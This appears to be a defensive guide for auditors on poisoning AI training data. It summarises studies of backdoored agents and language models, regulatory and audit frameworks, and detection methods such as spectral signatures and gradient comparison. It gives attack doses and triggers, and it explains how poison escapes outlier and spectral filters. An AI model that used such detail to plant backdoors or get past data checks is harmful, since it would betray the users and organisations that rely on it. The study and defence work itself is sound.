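Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the questions of harmful behaviour and later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Two of them, Carlini and Rando, had also worked on the 250-document study. The team pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned only this pre-training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. The team counted a test prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

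When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the backdoor survived all later training. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 92.7% in the largest (4 billion). The rate in the largest model was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. But Graf and colleagues had found that, after fine-tuning, larger models kept less of the opinions planted in them, so the effect of model size probably depends on what the attacker plants.

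Hu and colleagues' lower-dose result is more useful to compare with the 250-document experiment. In a single run with the rare trigger, they used 2,500 shorter documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. The attack succeeded 1.4% of the time. So roughly the amount of poisoned text that had reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study had only a small effect when the behaviour was complex and clean training followed. Even so, a 1.4% success rate could matter for an agent that many people use.

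Fine-tuning studies confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters but find very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attack makes a model reveal the text it was fine-tuned on. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 6.5% to 7.5% of that text almost word for word, and this share changed little as the data set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

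Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts. They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. Without it, nothing in the data links the odd behaviour to the name rather than to the task of listing numbers. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

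This matters to an auditor who tests a supplier's batch by training a small model on it alone. The batch may look harmless in that test but produce a backdoor once the organisation mixes in its own data. The test should use the same mixture as the real training run.

Some theory helps explain why dilution protects so little. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single artificial neuron and calculated how much stronger a trigger must be as the poisoned share of the data falls. If the share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times stronger in a model that can only weigh fixed features of its input, but only about three times stronger (100^¼ ≈ 3.2) in one that can learn new features, as modern networks do. They conclude that audits based on the simpler kind of model underestimate the risk. Their result doesn't show that the number of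 poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows, since the poisoned share still has some effect.

For sabotage, the percentage remains the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the poisoned share, so an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to poison data in proportion to the size of the data set.

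### How large a spot check has to be

Suppose *k* of the *N* items in a data set are poisoned and a reviewer reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each item is clean with a probability of 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is about (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. For a small poisoned share, this is very close to exp(−*nk*/*N*). The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is therefore

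P ≈ 1 − exp(−*nk*/*N*)

With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, a sample of 10,000 has a 22% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the sample size *n* must be about 3*N*/*k*, where *N* is the total number of documents and *k* is the number poisoned. Here that is about 120,000 documents, which would take one person about a year (2,000 hours) to read at a minute each.

The amount of data a reviewer must check depends on whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the data or a fixed number of documents. If attackers needed 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 95% chance of containing a poisoned one, whatever the size of the data set. If they need 250 documents, the reviewer must read 1.2% of the data (3/250) for the same chance, so the reviewer's work grows with the data set while the attacker's stays the same.

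Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a spot check to be realistic, though the answer depends heavily on *k*.

| Data | Items | Poisoned items | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training documents | 10 million | 250 | 120,000 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 50,000 | 250 | 600 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 50,000 | 50 | 3,000 |
| The hospital's purchased question-and-answer pairs | 40,000 | 50 | 2,400 |

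The auditor should choose *k* near the smallest number that has worked in a comparable setting, because smaller attacks are harder to find. For fine-tuning, this suggests 50 or fewer rather than 250, so a sample of 600 may be too small. Some attacks seem to need 750 or more, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

An auditor who knows where an attacker could have put the poison can check fewer documents. If only 100,000 of the 10 million documents come from pages that strangers can edit, and all 250 poisoned ones are among them, a random sample of 1,200 from that group is about as likely to include a poisoned document as a random sample of 120,000 from the whole set. The smaller sample is no longer enough if the exposure map missed the route the attacker used.

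### Recognising what is in the sample

The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a poisoned item, but the reviewer must also recognise it. If they recognise each one with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − exp(−*rnk*/*N*). A reviewer who recognises one in ten poisoned documents would need to read 1.2 million of the 10 million documents, rather than 120,000, for the same chance of catching one.

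A reviewer can easily notice a page that breaks off into random characters, but might blame a faulty download because web data contains many broken pages. The repeated trigger is better evidence, but the reviewer has to see at least two poisoned documents to notice the repetition. A sample would need about 190,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least two. Software that searches for unusual strings shared by many documents can cover the whole data set, although someone then has to check its false alarms.

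Other poison gives a reader almost nothing to recognise. The lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained only numbers and no German, so *r* would be close to zero for someone reading them one at a time, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

### China's sampling rule

China's national standard for generative-AI services gives minimum sample sizes for checking training data (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It took effect in November 2025. Under its reference method, assessors pick at least 4,000 items at random from each type of data, such as text or images, and check them by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword searches or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

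If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, the manual sample has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. The automated sample of a million documents would almost certainly contain some, with an average of about 25. But the data would pass even if the software flagged every one, because the 98% pass mark allows 20,000 bad items in a sample of that size.

The rule is aimed at what the standard calls illegal and unhealthy information, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright. Such content can be common in web data, and 4,000 items are enough to estimate a rate of around 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points. A document of random characters fits none of these categories. A separate clause covers backdoors and requires providers to inspect the model itself for them regularly.

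## What law and audit frameworks ask an organisation to show

China's standard sets numerical requirements for organisations. The European Union's AI Act requires defences against data poisoning but sets no sample size or pass mark, and the relevant part doesn't apply yet. For now, auditors take most of their detailed questions from voluntary codes and industry bodies' frameworks.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

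Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems are mainly those for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Where appropriate, the technical measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data and on pre-trained components used in training.

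A provider that relies on prevention alone would struggle to meet this requirement. If it limits who can edit the training records, it still has to explain how it would notice a bad record and repair a model that had learned from one. But because the measures are required only "where appropriate", the provider can argue that a particular measure doesn't suit its system. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but the article names no metric for resistance to poisoning.

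Many systems that attackers have reason to poison fall outside the article. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the payments company's detector wouldn't be covered on that ground. The hospital's drafting assistant would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither this rule nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining. A provider that retrains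 its model every week on new records, any of which could be poisoned, can't tell from the text whether retraining changes the design.

### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard would make it easier to show compliance. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the matching legal requirement. By October 2026 only one had come out under the AI Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard deals with quality management and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It therefore doesn't help with Article 15(5).

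The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, and the German standards institute, DIN (2026), ran its public enquiry until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry (CEN and CENELEC, *prEN 18282*) gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To save time, the two bodies are temporarily letting AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that comments on a standard published this way will not be considered until its next version.

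The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), groups its measures against data poisoning under the Act's five verbs. It has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on acceptance criteria and on documenting the tests. Its stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, which Article 15(5) lacks.

Much will depend on those criteria, because the draft's definitions are lenient. To "detect" attacks, a measure need only be *intended* to identify them, so a filter that catches almost nothing still fits the definition. A provider may also replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with a different measure, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. But the draft helps defenders by defining data poisoning broadly. Like OWASP, it includes tampering with the documents a model looks up while answering,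 so a provider would have to protect its document store as well as its training data.

### The UK code and the French questionnaire

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to the code, developers who use training data from public sources will probably discover poison only after training, if at all, so they should record how the model uses the data and how they obtained it, including the address of each scraped page and the date and time of the download.

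The download time matters because of split-view poisoning through lapsed domains. If a developer learns that an attacker held a domain from March to June, the record shows whether the developer downloaded its copy in those months, but not whether the page was clean when it was downloaded.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard. That standard, EN 304 223, is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15(5).

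CNIL's questionnaire is also voluntary and sets no standard of proof. One of its questions is whether the logs would reveal an attack. To test this, an auditor can have a colleague change 20 labels in a test copy of the training data, then ask the team to work out from the logs alone which records changed, when, and from which account. For change control, the auditor can check whether a second person approved each of the last ten real changes to the data before training.

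Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, also requires organisations to secure the systems in which they process personal data. Where appropriate, this includes regularly testing whether the security measures are effective. Payment records and patients' messages are personal data, so a payments company or hospital in the EU has this duty whether or not its model is high-risk. The duty covers the integrity of processing systems, including training pipelines that handle personal data, although the GDPR doesn't mention poisoning.

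### Ten checks on data poisoning

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, provides much more detailed questions for auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The guidelines accompany the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures for AI. They are for audits of companies that develop, train and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones.

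Control DSP-21 requires a company to "define, implement and evaluate" measures that prevent data poisoning and continuously detect it, and it gives auditors ten checks. The Alliance leaves how to carry these out to auditors' professional judgement, so the evidence in the table is a suggestion. The last column shows whether each check, as worded, mainly tests that the control exists, that staff carry it out, or that it works.

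| What the auditor verifies | Evidence to request | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The company validates its sources of training and fine-tuning data | The approval record for each source, compared with the files that the last training run read | Carried out |
| It systematically checks data quality and removes corrupted, biased or suspicious data before training | Logs of every run with the number of items removed, and a sample of removed and kept items | Carried out |
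| It has automated monitoring for unusual patterns in data sets | The alert rules, the past year's alerts, and what staff did about each | Exists |
| It applies techniques such as adversarial training or data sanitisation to make the model more resilient | The training settings, and a comparison of models trained on the same poisoned data with and without the technique | Carried out |
| Its access controls restrict unauthorised changes and additions to the data | A list of accounts with write access, compared with current staff, and an attempt to write from an account without permission | Works |
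| It encrypts training data in storage and in transit | Storage and network settings, and a list of who can use the keys | Carried out |
| It has systems to detect tampering during collection, storage and training | The alerts that follow a harmless test change at each of these stages | Exists |
| Its incident plans cover the detection, investigation and repair of poisoning | The plan, and notes from a rehearsal that show how long staff took to identify affected models and restore clean data | Exists |
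| It trains staff to recognise and report poisoning | Attendance records, the course material, and reports that staff have made | Carried out |
| It uses automated tools to monitor data integrity continuously | Hash comparisons between approval and training, with an explanation for any gap in the log | Carried out |

By this count, three checks test whether something exists, six test whether staff carry it out, and only the one on access tests whether it works. Another reader might sort a few of them differently. For instance, the check on training techniques says they are meant to make the model more resilient. A strict auditor could demand proof that they do, while a lenient one might accept the training settings alone. No check covers what share of poisoned items the company's tools catch, or how many clean items they wrongly flag.

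Some of the checks also accept measures that do little against poisoning. Encryption protects data from someone who steals a disk or listens in on a network, but it doesn't stop records that were poisoned before they arrived or that an employee poisons from a valid account, because the company encrypts those along with the rest. Adversarial training usually means training a model on deliberately misleading inputs with the right answers. Researchers developed it mainly against inputs that fool a finished model, so a company could do it well and still be open to a backdoor.

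The quality check has a similar weakness. Software that looks for corrupted records would miss the fraudulent payments of 413.77, but the company could still show that it checks quality systematically.

### Provenance, integrity and testing

DSP-21 is easier to use alongside DSP-20, which covers provenance and has 14 checks. The most useful ones for poisoning cover whether the company documents every data source, records every transformation, keeps its logs, and tracks which version of the data went into each model.

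An auditor can test all of this by tracing records in both directions. For the backward trace, they pick 20 records at random from the current model's training data and ask where each came from and who has changed it. For the forward trace, they pick 20 records from one supplier's delivery and ask which models were trained on them. A company may do well on the backward trace but badly on the forward one, perhaps because its records don't show which models used each data set. If the supplier later turned out to be compromised, the company wouldn't know which models to withdraw.

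One of the provenance checks can hinder the investigation of an attack. The Alliance wants auditors to verify that the company securely deletes data sets when their retention period ends, but people may discover poison years after training, when the original records are gone. The same control requires the company to keep logs and metadata about where data came from. Adding hashes of individual records would be sensible, because the company could then check whether a known poisoned file had been in the data. Hashes wouldn't help it find poison that nobody has identified yet, so the retention period should take account of how long the model will be in use.

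DSP-23, on data integrity, adds eight checks, but most of them repeat earlier ones. Access controls, encryption and staff training appear in all three controls, and the check on automated integrity monitoring is almost the same in DSP-21 and DSP-23. A company could satisfy eight of the 32 checks with one list of accounts, one set of encryption settings and one training register. An audit report that counts passed checks would make the company's evidence look broader than it is. DSP-23 also adds a useful check that procedures for dealing with integrity problems exist and are followed.

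AIS-05, on security testing, comes closest to checking whether the defences work. One of its five checks is whether the company does adversarial testing and properly mitigates the findings. Examples of what such testing covers include poisoning, evasion (fooling a finished model), extraction and misuse. A company that tests only for evasion can still say it does adversarial testing, and one whose poisoning test is too weak to find anything has nothing to mitigate. An auditor should therefore ask for the design of the test as well as its findings, including what kind of poison the testers used, how much they added, and whether the people running the filter knew about it.

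The Cloud Security Alliance does ask companies for security metrics in another control, AIS-03, and gives the "adversarial flag rate" as an example. An auditor can learn little about a data filter from this rate without knowing which records were poisoned. In the earlier seeded test, the payments company's filter flagged 2,400 of 100,500 records, or about 2.4%. A filter that flagged 2,400 clean records and missed all the poison would have the same rate.

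### Where the auditor's sample comes from

Auditors often check whether staff carry out a control by sampling records, and the result can depend on which list they sample from. The payments company's filter ran on 46 of the year's 52 weekly batches. If the auditor picks ten entries from the filter team's logs, all ten will show that the filter ran, because a batch that skipped it left no entry. The auditor would conclude that staff always carry out the control.

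For its control on software development, the Alliance tells auditors to get a full inventory of the models a company has developed or modified and to cross-check it against the logs of training jobs. The same approach works for batches of data. The training system's own logs list all 52, including the six that went straight into training. Even then, a small sample can miss the problem:

chance of missing all six = (46/52) × (45/51) × (44/50) × … (one factor for each batch in the sample)

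The chance is 53% with five batches and 26% with ten. The auditor would need 20 of the 52 to bring it below 5%. Since both sets of logs are electronic, it is easier to compare them in full and list every batch that appears in only one.

Auditors then need to find out whether anyone approved the gap. Under GRC-04, which covers exceptions to company policy, they look for recent exceptions and check that each was formally requested and approved. The Alliance specifically mentions the use of unvetted training data sets. If a manager approved the six batches and someone filtered them in January, before the next training run, the harm may have been small. If nobody knew about the gap, the company's controls also failed to reveal that one of them had stopped.

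SAFE-AI, a report from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, covers the earlier step of choosing which controls to assess. It divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data. It links threats from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Assessors can then start from a threat instead of working through a checklist in order. For a poisoned batch in the holidays, they would look at controls on provenance, write access, pipeline changes and the integrity of stored information, and spend little time on encryption.

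NIST's assessment method lets auditors examine each control by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing. Documents and interviews can show that a data filter exists and that staff use it, but only a test can show what it catches.

### When the model comes from someone else

A customer that buys a finished model usually can't do most of these checks, because it sees neither the training data nor the logs. It has to rely on what the supplier shows it, often an independent auditor's report or a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to confirm that such assessments cover the model training environments and data pipelines. Customers have reason to check this too, because even a good security report may cover only the servers on which they use the model.

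The hospital from the earlier example is a customer for its base model but does its own fine-tuning, so it has to split the checks between the two.

| Topic | Base model from the supplier | The hospital's own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A list of sources and the supplier's approval process | Approval records for the purchased pairs, the web pages and the clinicians' corrections |
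| Filtering | Test results that name the type of poison and the false positive rate | The hospital's own run logs and seeded test |
| Access | An independent report that covers the training systems | A list of everyone who can edit the data, including clinicians who submit corrections |
| Incidents | A contractual duty to notify the hospital, with a deadline | A rehearsal in which staff remove a bad source and return to an earlier model |
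| Testing | The supplier's results, plus the hospital's tests of the model it received | Tests after every monthly update |

Commercial secrecy will limit what can go in the middle column. A supplier may refuse to name its data sources, and a single hospital has little power to insist. The hospital can still ask for results that reveal no training data, such as how many of 1,000 planted documents the filter caught. If the supplier has no such result, the hospital needs stronger tests of its own or a different supplier.

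A company that builds a high-risk AI system on a purchased model can be legally responsible for that system as its provider. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. Article 15(5) covers pre-trained components as well as training data, so the company would have to show what it had done about a poisoned base model that it couldn't inspect.

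### How HITRUST scores a data filter

Most audit checks are pass or fail, but HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, can score a requirement on five levels. These levels distinguish having a control from having evidence that it works. HITRUST's AI security assessment includes a requirement to sanitise data sets, which means removing harmful or suspicious items before training.

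In HITRUST's most thorough assessment, under version 11 of its framework, each level has a fixed weight. An assessor rates the requirement at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on each level, multiplies each rating by that level's weight and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for the payments company before anyone runs a seeded test. The 75% rating for implementation is an assumption about how the assessor would treat the six batches that skipped the filter.

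| Level | What it means for the filter | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A written rule requires staff to filter every batch | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| Procedure | Instructions explain who runs the filter, when and how | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Implemented | Staff actually filter the batches | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Measured | The company regularly measures how well the control performs | 10 | 0% | 0 |
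| Managed | The company uses those measurements to correct problems | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 65 |

If the company had filtered all 52 batches, it would have scored 75 without measuring the filter. HITRUST bases certification on average scores across groups of requirements, so higher scores on other requirements can make up for a low score on this one. Its shorter assessments score only the implementation level.

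A company might get full marks for measurement without showing that its filter works. A monthly report on the share of batches filtered is a useful measurement that would have exposed the holiday gap, but it could show 100% every month while the filter missed every poisoned record. For this requirement, an assessor should look for two figures: the share of data that goes through the filter and the share of poisoned records in that data that the filter catches. To reach the "managed" level, the company would then have to show, for example, that it closed the gap after the report, improved the filter after a seeded test, and repeated both measurements.

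### Passing without a detection rate

An organisation could plausibly pass such an audit without knowing whether it can detect any poison. Suppose the payments company switches to a filter that rejects only records with missing fields or impossible amounts. It approves its sources, filters all 52 batches, encrypts the data, trains its staff and limits who can edit the records. Its monitoring raises alerts, mostly about damaged files. It also has an incident plan and tests the finished detector against inputs designed to fool it. An auditor who follows the wording of the ten checks could tick every one, even though the filter would catch none of the fraudulent payments of 413.77.

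Defenders of the frameworks can answer that this auditor would have read them carelessly. DSP-21 requires the company to evaluate its measures, and evaluating a detector requires finding out what it detects. AIS-05 includes poisoning as a subject for adversarial tests. Another control, AIS-02, has auditors assess whether the company's security baseline mitigates risks such as data poisoning, not just whether it exists.

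They also have good reason not to require a specific detection rate. A filter might catch 99% of poisoned documents that break off into random characters but only 2% of those written in normal prose, so a single figure would depend mostly on which poison the tester chose. If a framework prescribed the test poison, companies would tune their filters to it, and attackers would use something else. A detection rate also doesn't measure every useful defence. Limits on write access can keep poison out altogether, and good provenance records help a company recover from an attack that its filter missed.

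These are good arguments against a universal pass mark, but frameworks should still require the measurement. They can require a company to report a result without setting a minimum, as Article 15 of the AI Act does for accuracy. The company would report the kind and amount of poison it used in the test, the share it caught and the false positive rate. The auditor would then judge whether the test matched the threats in the exposure map. In joint guidance issued in May 2025, the NSA and its partners already call for developers of base models to supply evidence that their filters work.

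The Alliance asks for this kind of measurement elsewhere in the same guidelines. For privacy technologies, it asks for metrics of effectiveness such as the privacy loss budget, a standard mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person. It also wants companies to use specific metrics to monitor how well filters on a running model's inputs work. Poisoning may lack an equivalent because the field has no agreed unit for it. That makes results from different companies hard to compare, but a company can still test its own filter each year against the same set of attacks, adding new ones as researchers publish them.

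An auditor can already ask for a result under the current version of DSP-21, because it requires the measures to be evaluated. If the payments company can't say what its filter catches, the auditor can record that the company has a filter and runs it on every batch, but has not evaluated it.

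## Testing the training data: the OWASP tests and their indicators

The payments company can't say what its filter catches until someone runs a test with a known answer. OWASP published version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025 to give testers repeatable procedures. The guide's files contain 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Two concern poisoned data sets, AITG-MOD-03 for training sets in general and AITG-INF-05 for fine-tuning.

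Neither is among the five data tests, which cover exposure of training data, diversity, harmful content, and data minimisation and consent. An organisation that gave its data team only these tests could have nobody looking for planted records.

mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a condensed version of the guide that a GitHub user wrote for AI agents, lists seven indicators for the two tests. The last column of the table suggests how an auditor could measure each one.

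| Test | Indicator | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-03 | Unusual behaviour on particular trigger inputs | Attack success rate, compared with the rate without the trigger |
| MOD-03 | Worse performance on targeted categories | Error rate per category, compared with a model trained on clean data |
| MOD-03 | Statistical anomalies in the training data | Share of planted poison that a detector flags, and its false positive rate |
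| INF-05 | Fine-tuning accepts unvalidated data | Whether a test batch with no approval record gets into a training run |
| INF-05 | Behaviour deviates after fine-tuning | Answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after |
| INF-05 | Weak access controls on the pipeline | Whether an account without permission can add a record |
| INF-05 | No integrity check after fine-tuning | Whether anyone notices a swapped model file |

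The condensed version has some gaps that may not be in the original. It gives MOD-03 the highest priority but leaves it off the shortlist of tests for chatbots, and none of its shortlists include INF-05. It also allows only 15 to 20 minutes for all seven model tests. In that time a tester could try a few known triggers but couldn't retrain a model to see how the data affects it.

OWASP's other guide, the AI Exchange, names five methods for detecting the statistical anomalies: outlier detection, spectral signatures, activation clustering, Reject on Negative Impact, and gradient fingerprinting. It advises running them on new data before training and on data already in the set. Data-quality certification is a poor substitute. OWASP points out that the ISO/IEC 5259 series, the international standard for data quality in machine learning, doesn't mention ways to detect malicious changes.

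### Outliers in the raw data

The cheapest method describes each item by a number, such as a payment's amount, and flags the items furthest from the rest. The usual score is the distance between the item's value *x* and the mean μ, in standard deviations σ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Analysts often flag any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. If the payments company's transactions average 80 with a standard deviation of 120, the fraudulent payments of 413.77 are 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and pass. If the analyst instead counts how often each exact amount occurs, 500 payments of 413.77 stand out from neighbouring amounts that occur two or three times each. The method can catch the poison only if the analyst measures something that the poison makes unusual. An attacker could avoid both checks with a trigger that combines common features, such as a small payment to a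 garden centre on a Tuesday morning.

For text, a useful measure is perplexity, calculated by a language model trained on trusted text. Documents that break off into random characters score very high. Tables, computer code and damaged web pages do too, so someone has to separate them from the poisoned documents. A false statement in good prose scores about the same as a true one.

Outliers can also hide each other. Suppose 1,000 clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single poisoned item with a value of 10 has a *z* of about 10. If the attacker adds 100 such items, the mean rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation to 3.0, so each item has a *z* of only 3.0. Measuring distance from the median, and dividing it by a median-based measure of spread, largely prevents this.

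### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, its representation, before it produces an output. A network that has learned a backdoor has to represent the trigger somehow, so the poisoned items may have something in common in these lists even when nothing about them looks odd in the raw data. The spectral method searches for that common feature in five steps:

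1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the items with one label, such as every payment labelled "legitimate", and record the representation *h* of each.
3. Subtract the group's average representation μ from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each item by its squared projection on that direction, *s* = ((*h* − μ) · *v*)², and flag the highest scores.

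In a small example, ten payments are labelled "legitimate", two of them are poisoned, and each payment's representation has only two numbers. The first number is 1 for half of the clean payments and half of the poisoned ones, and −1 for the rest. The second is 2 for the eight clean payments and 7 for the two poisoned ones. The averages are 0 and 3, so after centring, the second number is −1 for the clean payments and 4 for the poisoned ones. The variance is 1 for the first number and 4 for the second, which makes the second number the main direction. Squaring the centred second number gives each clean payment a score of 1 and each poisoned one a score of 16.

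This works only if the poison adds more variation than the ordinary differences between items. If poison makes up a share ε of the group and lies a distance δ from the clean items, it adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in its direction. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4. When clean items vary little in that direction, the poison determines the main direction if the added variance exceeds the largest ordinary variance. The table shows how large δ must be for this to happen, in standard deviations of the most variable ordinary direction.

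| Poisoned items | Items in the group | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 32 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 63 |

Clean data therefore makes the poison harder to detect, with little effect on the attack itself. The auditor can strengthen the signal by running the method on smaller groups, such as one supplier's records or the comments from one website. If all 250 poisoned documents are in a group of 5,000, the gap needed falls from 63 to 4.6. Language-model data has no class labels to group by, so the auditor has to choose groups anyway.

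If more than half of a group is poisoned, the clean items lie further from the average and get higher scores, so a filter would remove them and keep the poison. This could happen in a small group, such as the web pages about a rare disease. The method also needs a model that has learned the backdoor, because a small test model that hasn't learned it can't be expected to represent the trigger.

### Activation clustering

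Activation clustering uses the same representations, also called activations. For each label, a program usually compresses each item's activations to about ten numbers, then divides the items into two clusters so that each item is as close as possible to the centre of its cluster. If the "legitimate" label contains frauds with a trigger alongside honest payments, the two kinds may fall into separate clusters, because different features lead the network to classify them as legitimate.

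The program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the analyst needs some way to tell whether the division means anything. One clue is size, since poison is usually the smaller part. Another is the silhouette, which compares an item's average distance to the others in its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the other cluster, *b*:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

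A value near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and a value near 0 means the split is arbitrary. The average for the ten payments above is about 0.75. But unpoisoned data can separate just as clearly, for instance into card payments and bank transfers.

A better check is to train a new model without the smaller cluster and see how it classifies the items left out. If it classifies most of them as "fraud", their "legitimate" labels are suspect. If its classifications match the existing labels, the cluster is probably either a different kind of legitimate payment or a clean-label attack, which this check can't detect because the labels are correct.

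Dilution is also a problem for clustering. If a few hundred items in a million are poisoned, splitting the data into two compact clusters will almost certainly divide the clean items and leave the poisoned ones in one cluster with many of them.

### Reject on Negative Impact

This method, known as RONI, ignores what an item looks like and measures what it does to the model. The tester trains one model on a small base set and another on the same set plus the item in question, then compares their accuracy *A* on separate test data:

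impact = *A*(with the item) − *A*(without it)

Repeating this with several random base sets and averaging the results reduces the noise. The tester rejects items whose impact is clearly negative.

Suppose a spam filter trained on a small base set classifies 190 of 200 test emails correctly. After the tester adds one spam email stuffed with words from legitimate mail to the training set, the filter gets only 183 right, an impact of −3.5 percentage points. If adding an ordinary email changes the result by at most two test emails, this one should be rejected. RONI is suited to detecting sabotage in which single items do visible damage.

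It is much weaker against backdoors. The payments company's detector scores 98% on ordinary payments with the backdoor in place, so a comparison on those payments would reveal little even if the tester removed all 500 poisoned records at once. Adding triggered frauds to the test data would help, but the tester must already know the trigger. Even then, removing one poisoned record leaves 499, which are probably enough to keep the backdoor working. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, poison that did nothing by itself produced a backdoor once clean data joined it, so a small base set can make an item look safer than it is.

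RONI is too slow for large data sets. If training took one minute, testing a million items once each would take almost two years. A more practical version leaves out whole batches, such as everything from one supplier. It can detect damage that no single record causes, though it can't identify the records responsible.

### Comparing gradients

For each training item, the training program calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per weight. Each number shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on that item. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient to reduce the error. OWASP describes gradient fingerprinting only briefly, as a comparison of how much influence items have during retraining. There are two common ways to compare this influence.

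The first starts from a symptom. Suppose the company has discovered that its detector approved a fraud of 413.77. An analyst calculates the gradient *g*ₜ for that payment with the label "legitimate", and the gradient *g*ᵢ for each training item. If η is the learning rate, one training step on item *i* changes the error on the symptom by about

−η (*g*ᵢ · *g*ₜ)

A large positive product means training on item *i* made the wrong approval more likely. Sorting the training records by this product should put many of the planted ones near the top. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* recommends a related technique, influence functions, for finding the training points with the most impact. The functions estimate how the finished model would differ without a given item, so they do a similar job to RONI without all the retraining.

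The second way needs no symptom. The analyst compares the gradients of training items with one another and looks for groups that pull the weights in nearly the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) / (|*g*ᵢ| |*g*ⱼ|)

Items that teach the same backdoor should have a cosine well above 0, even if their wording differs and their labels are correct. But duplicates, form letters and any group of legitimate items on a narrow subject also score well above 0, so this search is likely to raise many false alarms. An item's gradient is close to zero and mostly noise once the model has learned the item thoroughly, so analysts do better with a copy of the model saved early in training.

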